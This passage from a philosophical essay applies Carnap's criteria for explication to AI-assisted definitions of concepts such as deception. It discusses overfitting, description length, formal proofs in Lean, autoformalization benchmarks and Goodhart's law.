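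Opus 4.5 was also the judge model, and Drucker and Mahowald checked its verdicts against human ones. They and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of the Opus chains without knowing which round each came from. A counterexample was valid if the definition misclassified the case. The five raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of these disagreements Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it.

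Opus and the humans agreed on some cases. They all accepted a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game as a counterexample to a definition of a game as an activity done for fun. They all rejected a counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away, but two miles can be close in the countryside. They disagreed about whether children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game. Opus insisted that it is and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, while four of the five humans said it isn't.

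Agreement beyond chance was modest. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the majority of the humans. A majority vote removes some of the individual raters' errors, so it is fairer to compare Opus with single humans. Kappa for those pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans. Opus thus ranked the counterexamples about as sensibly as a person would, but it was far too lenient. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the rates it produced as upper bounds.

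Over the 50 rounds of the longer game, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's rating of the definitions' accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Its rating for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end.

The accuracy ratings stopped rising after round 2, while the definitions kept getting longer. The fall from 48% to 9% may therefore not be a sign of improvement, even though a better definition has fewer valid counterexamples. A likely explanation is that the models were fixing problems that didn't exist. The instructions told the reviser to change the definition in response to a counterexample, but even a lenient judge accepted only 21% of the counterexamples in these chains, so about four repairs in five responded to an invalid one. Anyone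 using this procedure to improve an AI system's definition of deception should probably have a person or a separate model remove invalid counterexamples before any repair, though Drucker and Mahowald didn't test this.

The concepts also differed fairly consistently from chain to chain. Opus judged 55% of its own counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" valid, but only 12% of those for "mistake". In the definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. A condition that keeps disappearing and coming back may mark a choice that people have to make for themselves.

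No humans played the same game, so the study can't show whether people would have done better over 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions of causation, but that took many people many years. Stronger models than these four now exist and might well write better counterexamples, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them yet. A reviser that has to respond to every counterexample would still make needless changes whenever it got a bad one.

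### Patches and overfitting

Human philosophers produced something similar after Gettier. According to Williamson, they added an "or" to a definition of knowledge that was too narrow and an "and" to one that was too wide. Each repair tended to make the definition too wide or too narrow in other cases. The definitions grew so complicated that ordinary speakers would have had trouble understanding them, although they were supposed to describe a concept those speakers use all the time.

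Williamson compares this with overfitting, a familiar problem in statistics. For any n measurements of a quantity at different points, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower that fits them all exactly. Some of the measurements will contain errors, and the curve will fit those too. It will usually swing about between the points and predict new measurements badly. Scientists generally prefer a simpler curve that misses some points, partly because they can use the misses to decide which measurements to check.

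A short definition can help reveal mistakes in the verdicts used to test it. Suppose most speakers misread one of the stories in a survey about deception. If a definition includes a special clause for that story, it matches their verdict and nobody notices the mistake. A shorter definition without that clause conflicts with the verdict, which gives people a reason to reread the story.

The argument from overfitting gives simplicity a larger role than Carnap did, because a more complicated definition can match the known cases better and still do worse on new ones. Simplicity matters more when the verdicts on cases are less reliable, which Weinberg sums up in the motto "more noise means simpler curves". If every verdict were certain, there would be much less reason to resist a patch.

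To check an AI-written definition for this problem, a tester can hide half of the cases until the definition is finished, then calculate its agreement score on each half. If a 95-word version beats the original 11-word version on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the extra 84 words are probably patches for the visible cases.

### Definition plus exceptions

Weinberg complains that philosophers have no good tools for trading simplicity against fit. Statisticians have one that could be adapted, the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the version that Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls crude, it recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

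L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D|H) is the length of the data when someone describes them with the help of the hypothesis. For a definition, the data are the verdicts on a list of cases, and describing them with its help means listing the exceptions.

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied the idea to decision trees, which classify objects through a series of questions and so work much like definitions. They imagine two people who have the same list of objects, but only one of them knows how to classify each object. That person has to send the classifications to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending them one by one costs a bit per object. It is often cheaper to send a rule and then name the objects that break it. If there are k exceptions among n objects, naming them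 costs

log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n. The first term pays for saying how many exceptions there are, and the second for saying which ones.

Suppose speakers have judged 100 possible cases of deception, and everyone has agreed to write definitions with a fixed set of 32 building blocks. The blocks include conditions such as "causes a false belief" and "on purpose", and the words "and", "or" and "not". Choosing one block takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The exception counts in this table are invented.

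| Definition | Blocks | Bits for the definition | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a false belief | 1 | 5 | 12 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Causes a false belief and on purpose | 3 | 15 | 3 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| The same, with an "and not" clause for each exception | 12 | 60 | 0 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

Adding "and on purpose" takes 10 bits and saves almost 33, because it rules out nine honest mistakes at once. The three remaining exceptions are a magic trick, a detective novel that makes its readers suspect the wrong character, and a fake scam email in a training course that the employees signed up for. A clause that covers one of them, such as "and not a magic trick", takes 15 bits and saves only 5. The fully patched definition matches every verdict but has the worst total. A single clause that covered all three, such as "and not with the other person's consent",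 would also take 15 bits but save 17, so it would be worth adding. The score therefore permits general repairs and penalises narrow ones like those that piled up in Drucker and Mahowald's chains.

It assumes that a bit used to state the definition counts as much as a bit used to record exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest allow other weights and describe the choice as a bias against large trees or against many exceptions. In this example, the patched definition would beat the middle one if each bit for exceptions counted more than about 2.6 times as much as a bit for the definition. A lawyer who can't accept any exceptions might reasonably use a weight like that.

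### Whose language?

The length of a definition depends on the language it is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which can be used to show how serious this is. Something is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the paradox shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that people can project onto new cases from those they can't.

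Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker treats as basic. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". Green things are those that are grue if people examine them before the date, and bleen if they don't.

Definitions of deception have the same problem. Someone who likes the patched definition could replace one of the 32 blocks with a new word, "deceives*", that means exactly what the definition's 12 blocks mean. The definition would then take 5 bits instead of 60, and its total would fall to 11.7, by far the best. Counting the bits needed to define any new word would prevent this, but it wouldn't explain why the original 32 blocks should be basic.

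A theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs that produce the same data differ in length by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the data. With enough data, that difference is negligible. But Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little use for small samples, and 100 verdicts are a very small sample. The best two definitions in the table are only about 23 bits apart, and the constant could easily be larger than that.

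A better reply is to restrict which words may count as basic. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that the complexity of a theory's assumptions and the notion of direct measurement have to be characterised together. For definitions, this suggests that people should be able to apply a basic word to a case without first checking other conditions. "Deceives*" fails because a person would have to check five conditions to see whether it applies. "Grue" arguably fails too, because someone who has lost track of the date can tell a green stone from a blue one but can't tell whether a stone they are examining for the first time is grue.

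This difference matters because, as Norton points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Goodman's argument depends on the two pairs of words being perfectly symmetrical. Norton thinks this dependence defeats what was supposed to be new in the riddle. A defender of "grue" could reply that what counts as direct depends on how people have learned to see. That may be true of some imaginary community, but people who have to agree on a definition of deception already share most of their ordinary vocabulary.

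They can also check how much the choice of vocabulary affects the result. In the example, "causes a false belief and on purpose" has the lowest total of the three whenever a block takes 3 to 16 bits, which corresponds to a vocabulary of 8 to about 65,000 blocks. If two reasonable vocabularies gave different definitions the lowest total, people couldn't use the score to choose between them and would have to argue about which words are basic. For deception, they would probably argue about "on purpose". People apply it to each other without much difficulty, but it is far less clear how to check whether it applies to a chatbot.

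## Exactness: when a formal definition is precise but means something else

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot did something "on purpose" might try to define deception in a formal language, where fixed rules determine what follows from each term and a computer could check every inference. Such a definition would meet Carnap's criterion of exactness about as well as any definition can, but it might define something other than deception.

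### How much precision to ask for

Carnap's three kinds of concept require different amounts of precision. For deception, the classificatory concept would be "deceptive", the comparative one "more deceptive than", and the quantitative one a score, say from 0 to 100. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, a Czech edition of his chapter on explication, describes quantitative concepts as the most effective tools science has. He also complains that scientists, especially psychologists and social scientists, sometimes think they have to settle for a classificatory concept when they can't find a quantitative one, and overlook the comparative concepts in between.

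For comparative concepts, Carnap prefers to start from "at least as much as" rather than "more than". If x ≥ y means "answer x is at least as deceptive as answer y", then x and y are equally deceptive when x ≥ y and y ≥ x, and x is more deceptive when x ≥ y but not y ≥ x. We can't define "equally" from "more" in this way, because if neither answer is more deceptive, they might be equal or they might be impossible to compare. Carnap gives the work of a physicist and a historian as an example of things that may be impossible to compare.

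A numerical score makes every pair of cases comparable. Suppose one chatbot invents a source and another flatters a user with true but selective praise. One must score higher than the other, or they must tie, even if nobody knows how to compare them. Two laboratories that weight lies and flattery differently could then rank the same chatbots differently, and "longer training makes chatbots more deceptive" could be true on one score and false on the other. A comparative concept that applied only to answers to the same question would be less precise, but it might support statements that hold in both laboratories. Carnap similarly suggests that it is easier to test which of two people knows more physics than to compare one person's knowledge of physics with the other's knowledge of history. He also allows that some psychological concepts may have no adequate quantitative explicatum, and forcing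 numbers on those would probably make them less fruitful.

### Close to the concept, but different from it

A formal definition has to be close enough to the informal concept to count as a definition of it. But it also has to differ, because people usually want a formal definition in order to learn something they couldn't see from the informal concept. Philosophers call this the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal definition of deception is useless if it only repeats what everyone knew, but if it has surprising consequences, it may define something other than deception.

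Carnap's work on confirmation shows that a formal definition can be precise and still mean something other than its author intended. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they could mean that P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, such as 0.9. They could also mean that P(H|E) is higher than P(H), the probability of H without the evidence. Suppose a new experiment lowers the probability of a well-supported theory from 0.99 to 0.95. The result confirms the theory in the first sense but counts against it in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap failed to distinguish the two senses in parts of his 1950 book. Carl Hempel had derived the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other from assumptions that each sound plausible. Some of these assumptions concern the first sense and others the second, so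 the derivation fails once we distinguish them.

"Paradox" therefore seems too strong a word. A formalization can agree with the informal concept on every case people have judged so far and still have consequences nobody had noticed. But if an AI system writes a formal definition of deception that implies thermostats deceive people, somebody still has to find out whether this is a discovery about deception or a mistake in formalizing the concept.

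### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians now have to deal with this difficulty regularly, because AI systems write enormous amounts of formal mathematics. Much of it is in Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. The part of Lean that checks proofs, its kernel, is small, and other programs can check exported proofs independently, as the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote a proof. Here is a short theorem that Lean accepts:

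```
theorem honest (falseAnswers score : Nat) (h : falseAnswers < 0) :
    score = 100 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero falseAnswers)
```

In this theorem, a chatbot scores 100 if its number of false answers is below zero. That number is a "Nat", one of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it can't be below zero. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, and the last line proves it using only the fact that no natural number is below zero. The same proof would work for a score of 7. Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't certify that the statement has anything to do with honesty, which only the variable names suggest.

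A formal statement can also be wrong because it is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement compiles, meaning Lean can process it without errors. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it.

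A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right, because it rules out mistakes that would have made the statement false. The company Axiom relies on this kind of evidence for its formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the definitions needed to understand the statement. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and describes the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. That seems reasonable for a list, since a mistake that left out a group would make the theorem false. But a proof does not protect against mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, like the impossible condition in the theorem about honesty.

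The formal statement may also be a different result from the one people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture itself. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many of the informal and formal versions in the release differ "in subtle or significant ways".

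The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, a public build report shows Lean accepting a proof that one counterexample exists, while the papers also claim infinitely many. Readers need to know which statement the proof establishes, though the difference is no reason to doubt the proof.

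Authors who formalize their own papers know what they meant, which helps them notice when a formal definition means something else. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model formalize their own papers. Nobody has the same advantage with "deception", because no single author decided what the word means.

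### A rock that maximizes utility

A definition can go wrong in this way even if it fits on one line. Economists and decision theorists often describe an agent as something that maximizes a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or course of action. Someone might turn this into a definition:

A system is an agent if some utility function exists that its behaviour maximizes.

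Let B be the set of behaviours that the system could conceivably show, and b* the one it actually shows. The system is then an agent if there is a function u such that

u(b*) ≥ u(b) for every b in B.

Now take a rock that lies in a field all day. Its actual behaviour b* is lying still. Define u by

u(b) = 1 if b = b*, and u(b) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a definition counts a system as an agent if its behaviour maximizes some utility function. A rock then counts as an agent, because its behaviour maximizes the function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. The same argument works for every system, since we can always choose a function that assigns 1 only to what the system does. Requiring the system's behaviour to be the only maximum wouldn't help, because every other behaviour gets 0.

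A system that responds to its circumstances, as real agents do, also maximizes some utility function. Let π(s) be what the system does in situation s, and define u(s, a) as 1 if the action a is π(s) and 0 otherwise. The system then maximizes u in every situation. For the rock, π(s) might be rolling when someone kicks it and lying still when nobody does.

This definition is exact, since it has no borderline cases, but it is useless because it counts everything as an agent. If half the cases on a list are agents, its agreement score is 0.5, and any law about agents that uses it must also be true of rocks. The mistake is in the words "some utility function exists". When people say that a cat is trying to get at the fish, they mean that something in the cat helps to produce its behaviour and would make it look for another way in if someone closed the door. The formal definition only requires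 that an observer could write down a suitable function afterwards. A formal definition of deception could fail for the same reason if it only required some set of beliefs and aims to fit a chatbot's output.

Allowing only simple utility functions would not exclude a rock that rolls downhill, because "be as low as possible" is a simple function and the rock does fairly well by it. Which functions count as simple, and where the system's boundary lies, may also depend on how an observer describes the situation.

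Still, exactness made the flaw easy to find. Nobody could have proved that rocks are agents in the everyday sense, because the everyday concept is too vague to prove much about. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, explain how formal theories allow interpretations that their authors never had in mind. Suppose a theory about pets includes the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket". Without a rule that fish live in water, the theory is consistent with an interpretation in which Nemo is a fish and "the bucket" is a dry cage. They think most theories have too few constraints to exclude all such interpretations. People tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and a definition of "agent" that fails to exclude rocks has the same kind of gap.

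### How often machine-written definitions are faithful

Researchers have measured how faithful machine-written formal definitions in mathematics are to their informal sources. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 passages from 103 graduate textbooks, including some 10,000 definitions, and had language models translate definitions and theorem statements into Lean. The best setup for definitions used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a detailed prompt and worked examples. Of its definitions, 28.5% compiled, and a judge model rated 58.5% of those as faithful, so only 16.7% of all its definitions passed both tests.

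Compiling was a poor guide to faithfulness. Kimina 7B, a smaller model trained to formalize mathematics, produced theorem statements that compiled 27.3% of the time, but the judge rated only 8.4% of those as faithful.

The judge, CriticLean 32B, also made mistakes, and was right on 80% of a separate set of labelled definitions. If a fifth of its verdicts were also wrong in the main experiment, the true share of faithful definitions among those that compiled could be from 38.5% to 78.5%, and the share that passed both tests would be between 11% and 22%. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, was right 86% of the time, but Patel and colleagues chose the cheaper open model.

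The models that wrote the definitions were all open-weight and well below the frontier, so the results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. By October 2026, for example, Claude had formally verified Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. The study is more useful as evidence that a definition can compile without being faithful to the intended meaning.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested whether newer models can recognize unfaithful translations. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in each informal text to the matching code and marking where the two differ in meaning. In one example, a textbook theorem concerns a vector space that may use either real or complex numbers, but the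 formal version covers only complex numbers. The textbook explains this choice earlier, not in the theorem itself. The faulty version was in an expert-made benchmark until other experts corrected it.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models at finding defects, averaged 93.1% accuracy in its overall verdicts across faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It scored 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of real defects found with the share of reported defects that are real. A model like this could help people recognize that a formal definition of deception needs work, but its list of problems might be incomplete.

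Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items, which left 85 of them open to two readings. The formal version was faithful on one reading and unfaithful on the other, so the right answer was that its faithfulness couldn't be determined. Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. When the researchers added text that settled which reading was meant, Astra judged the formal version correctly on both readings for 96.9% of these items. It could work with either reading, but usually assumed one instead of pointing out the ambiguity.

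This weakness matters a great deal for words like "deception". A textbook usually defines its terms, but someone who asks for a definition of deception has no such text to rely on. A model that rates a formal definition as faithful may just have interpreted the word the same way as the model that wrote the definition. People can reduce this risk by first clarifying the explicandum, as Carnap wanted, and giving the judging model examples of uses they do and don't intend.

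### Checking part of the meaning

Nobody can prove that a formal definition matches its intended meaning, because the intended meaning is informal. But people can check parts of the match, and the easiest way is to try the definition on a few cases with obvious answers. These should contain at least one case that the definition has to include and one that it has to exclude. Trying the definition of "agent" on a rock would have exposed its problem. Looking for a single chatbot that met the condition in the theorem about honesty would also have exposed the problem there quickly.

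People can also write down theorems that any good definition should imply. Alfred Tarski did this for truth with convention T, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a criterion for judging explications. For every sentence of the language, a definition of truth must imply a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Fuenmayor and Benzmüller apply a similar idea to whole arguments. They use automated theorem provers to check whether a formalization makes an argument valid, then whether the argument still supports or attacks the other arguments that its author meant it to. For deception, one could start with the argument "The clerk believed the timetable and wanted to help, so he didn't deceive the traveller." If a definition doesn't make this valid, it probably lacks a condition about belief or intention.

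A contradictory definition would pass every test that only checks whether the desired theorems follow from it, because anything follows from a contradiction. Testers should therefore also look for unwanted theorems, such as "everything is an agent".

Another check is to have someone who hasn't seen the original translate the formal definition back into ordinary prose. If the result is "a system is an agent if there is some way of scoring its behaviour that gives what it did the top score", most people will notice that something is wrong. A language model could do the translation, but the word "agent" in the code might lead it to describe what agents are normally like instead of what the code defines. GPT-4 seems to have made a similar mistake when Allen asked it to apply the official definition of "planet". Replacing all the suggestive names with letters first would be safer.

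Finally, several people can formalize the same concept separately and then try to prove that their definitions are equivalent. A case that satisfies only some of the definitions points to an ambiguity in the concept or a mistake in one of the formalizations.

The best example of such agreement is the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to show that no step-by-step method can solve certain mathematical problems. They needed a precise concept of an effectively calculable function, roughly one whose values a person could work out with pencil and paper by following fixed instructions, without any ingenuity. In 1936, Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on a notation for functions, the lambda calculus. Alan Turing independently proposed one based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions look very different, but Turing proved that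 the same functions satisfy both. The thesis is that these are exactly the effectively calculable functions. It isn't a theorem, because "effectively calculable" is an informal concept, but almost all logicians accept it.

Logicians accepted the formal definition of computability partly because several definitions proved equivalent, but also because of how Turing reached his. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, even after it was proved equivalent to a definition Gödel had helped develop. Turing's paper convinced him. Turing began with a person doing a calculation, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance, has only finitely many states of mind, and changes only a small part of the page at each step. He clarified the explicandum before he defined the explicatum. De Benedetto describes the work of Turing and his successors Robin Gandy and Wilfried Sieg as an explication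 that follows these two steps, as Carnap recommended.

The agreement between Church and Turing about what is computable was impressive because they had started from such different ideas. Ten language models that learned from much the same text might all define an agent as a system whose behaviour maximizes some utility function. Lean could then verify that the ten definitions are equivalent, even though a rock would satisfy them all, since whatever a rock does maximizes some utility function.

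## Fruitfulness: measuring what a definition makes possible, and what happens when the measure is the target

The definition that counts every rock as an agent is exact but not fruitful. Carnap describes a fruitful concept as "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", so an obvious test is to count those statements.

### Why counting theorems fails

Trivial changes of wording can turn one law into endlessly many. For example, if every chatbot that deceives its users loses some of their trust, then every chatbot that deceives its users on a Monday also loses some of their trust.

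Counting only new results that don't contain the defined word goes wrong in the opposite direction, because the count is then always zero. To see why, write the lie definition from the section on similarity as an explicit definition, which gives a condition in the old vocabulary for applying the new word:

x deceives y if and only if x tells y something x believes to be false, in order to make y believe it.

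People can translate any sentence containing "deceives" into one without the word by substituting the condition for it. Logicians call this property eliminability. It leads to another property, conservativeness, which means that the definition doesn't let people prove anything in the old vocabulary that they couldn't prove before.

If a proof uses the definition but its conclusion doesn't contain "deceives", the same conclusion can be proved without the definition. To show this, we replace "deceives" with the definition's condition in every line of the proof. The definition then has the same condition on both sides of "if and only if", so it is a truth of logic and doesn't need to be assumed. The other premises and the conclusion don't change, because they never contained the word. Each step is still valid, because it depended only on logical form and the replacement was the same throughout.

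A supposed definition that fails this test contains a hidden claim. Suppose an AI system writes that a thing deceives if it causes a false belief, and that a thing deceives only if it has an intention. These rules imply that anything that causes a false belief has an intention, but a stopped clock can cause a false belief without having one. The implied claim doesn't contain the word "deceives", so defining that word can't make it true. People who disagree about deception can agree that this is a fault.

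In 1884, the logician Gottlob Frege called definitions unfruitful if people could omit them without leaving a gap in any proof. Taken literally, this would make every explicit definition unfruitful, and interpreters still puzzle over what he meant. A useful definition must do something other than let people prove more in principle. It might give them shorter proofs, new questions or better predictions.

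### Compression

In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos described an argument that takes a few pages to prove with a handful of lemmas (intermediate results). In a standard system without lemmas, any proof of it would be too long to write down in the physical universe (recounted in Aryal, 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*). Definitions also save people from writing the same thing repeatedly, by naming concepts as lemmas name results.

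Suppose a phrase is p words long and people need it u times. Without a name for it, they write u·p words. With a name, they write the phrase once and the name u times, plus one more word to introduce the name. The compression gain is the difference:

gain = u·p − (p + u + 1) = (u − 1)·p − (u + 1)

Aryal uses the same calculation to decide whether naming a repeated piece of a proof makes the proof shorter.

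The condition in the lie definition is 16 words long. A safety policy that repeats it in six rules would use 96 words. Defining "deceives" once and using that word in each rule takes 23, a compression gain of 73 words. If only one rule needs the condition, the gain is −2. Compression gain depends on what else people write with the word, whereas description length, the earlier measure of simplicity, covers only the definition and its exceptions.

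AI systems introduce many names that don't shorten their proofs. Aryal compared 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean. The study covered names for intermediate claims, not definitions. The intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of mathlib's, mostly because the proof used a claim only once. OpenAI's proofs also left many repeated pieces unnamed, and achieved 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for mathlib's. Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, which fill proofs with repetitive steps. Among proofs that don't use them, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them, but human research projects without that editing still reached 82%.

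Compression is a poor guide to which names are worth having. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026) ranks possible lemmas by their save-value, which is how much longer a collection of proofs would become if each use of the lemma were replaced by its proof. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025), which uses proofs from another library, Metamath, reports a save-value of 114 for a lemma that 2 is not 0, whatever else one assumes, and 23 for a lemma about basic mathematical structures. Mathematicians often need the fact about 2, but they would not call it a discovery.

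Definitions may look unimportant by this measure. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) expanded mathlib's entries until only primitive terms were left. The longest came to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, although a typical entry is about 50 to 120 tokens long as written, even when it rests on hundreds of layers of other entries. Keeping only the definition-like entries as abbreviations provided little compression, so most of the saving apparently comes from lemmas and theorems. Definitions probably help mathematicians mainly in other ways, such as by suggesting which theorems to look for.

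### Programs that score concepts

Programs that invent mathematical concepts have needed a way to measure the worth of those concepts since the 1970s. AM, which Douglas Lenat described in 1977, used 243 hand-written heuristics to look for concepts and conjectures in elementary set theory and number theory. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues presented in 2000, built concepts with a few simple rules. For example, one rule adds "there is a z" to "x times z equals y", which gives "x divides y". Counting a number's divisors and requiring exactly two then gives the prime numbers.

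The same rules also produce endless useless concepts, so HR scored each concept with hand-written measures. Comprehensibility was higher for concepts built in fewer steps, applicability was the share of known objects that fell under the concept, and productivity depended on how often the program used the concept to build others.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn such a measure instead. They built an environment called FERMAT with rules like HR's. A language model wrote small programs that scored concepts, and an evolutionary search kept the best programs and had the model vary them. To test a scoring program, they let it guide FERMAT for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook it rediscovered.

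| Measure used to choose concepts | Average rediscovered, starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.4 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.6 |
| Written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 6.5 |
| Evolved with FunSearch, an existing method | 22.4 |
| Evolved with EvoAbstract, their new method | 24.0 |

The evolved measures were much better than the hand-written ones. EvoAbstract's small lead over FunSearch means little, because its results varied widely between runs and FunSearch did better from the two other starting points.

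These measures were trained to find concepts that people already valued. A fruitful concept missing from the textbook would have scored nothing, so the experiment can't show that the measures recognise new fruitful concepts. Even the best measures sometimes overrated "equals", which is useful early on but led to many redundant statements.

### Fruitful for what?

Carnap's wording suits physics and mathematics better than most other subjects. Philip Kitcher objects that biology and the earth sciences have few universal laws of the kind Carnap had in mind, and proposes that a concept is fruitful if it helps answer significant questions. Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck emphasise new knowledge about what the old concept was meant to describe.

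For Pinder, a new concept is fruitful to the extent that replacing the old one with it would help the people doing the explication reach their theoretical goals. In science, a goal is theoretical if reaching it would improve a theory, for example by letting it explain more or fit better with other theories.

He applies this to "planet". The International Astronomical Union wanted clear terms and a classification that reflected current knowledge of the solar system. Its draft definition, which would have included Pluto, was about as clear as the one it adopted. The adopted definition added that a planet must have cleared its neighbourhood, and this condition marks a large gap. Each of the eight planets has more than 5,000 times the mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. For Pluto, Eris and the largest asteroid, the ratio is at most 0.33. Astronomers think this gap reflects how the solar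 system formed, since bodies with a high ratio have swept up or scattered their neighbours. The adopted definition therefore served the Union's goals better.

The drawback is that people with different goals will measure fruitfulness differently, and Pinder accepts that comparing two concepts often takes judgement even when people share their goals. A lawyer and an engineer could disagree about which definition of deception is more fruitful and both be right. They could at least write down their goals before they see any definitions, as with the cases and weights for similarity.

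They also need to state the goals without using the word they want to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar point to the philosopher Howard Stein, who held that people have to use a language that belongs to none of the candidates when they ask which explicatum is better. "Predict which answers are deceptive" is useless as a goal, because every definition of "deceptive" would match its own classifications perfectly. "Predict which answers will cost users money" would be a fair test of both the lie definition and the effect definition.

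### Known only in hindsight

People choose a definition before they know what they can do with it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how much they can tell in advance. Of the 43,306 definitions in Mathlib written by people, contributors have listed 2,735 as the main definitions of their files. Gangloff compared several ways of telling these from the rest by calculating how often each one ranked a main definition above another from the same area of mathematics. Guessing would get 50% of these pairs right.

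Features of the definition itself, such as its length and what it builds on, got 61% right. Later use got 68%, and a judge model only 55%. For theorems, features available as soon as someone had proved the theorem got 78% right, and adding later use did not improve accuracy. When Gangloff applied the weights that worked for theorems to definitions, they got only 52% right.

A test on mathlib's history gave a similar result. Gangloff took the 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most-used 10% in a later version. Once he accounted for how much people already used each definition, its form didn't improve the prediction.

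This is decent evidence that a definition's fruitfulness is hard to see from its form, though it may not be impossible. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model far weaker than today's best, and the features were chosen for theorems. Even measures of later use identified the main definitions only moderately well. Contributors may list a definition as a main one because it is the file's topic, whether or not anyone uses it elsewhere.

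### When the score becomes the target

Someone who has a thousand AI-written definitions of deception can't wait years to see which one is useful, so they'll want to score them all now and keep the best. But by Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about statistical regularities that policymakers try to exploit. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a score such as the number of published results that use a definition.

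Regressional Goodhart happens because no score matches value perfectly. The highest score is probably due partly to luck, for example because the definition came out just before a burst of research on its topic.

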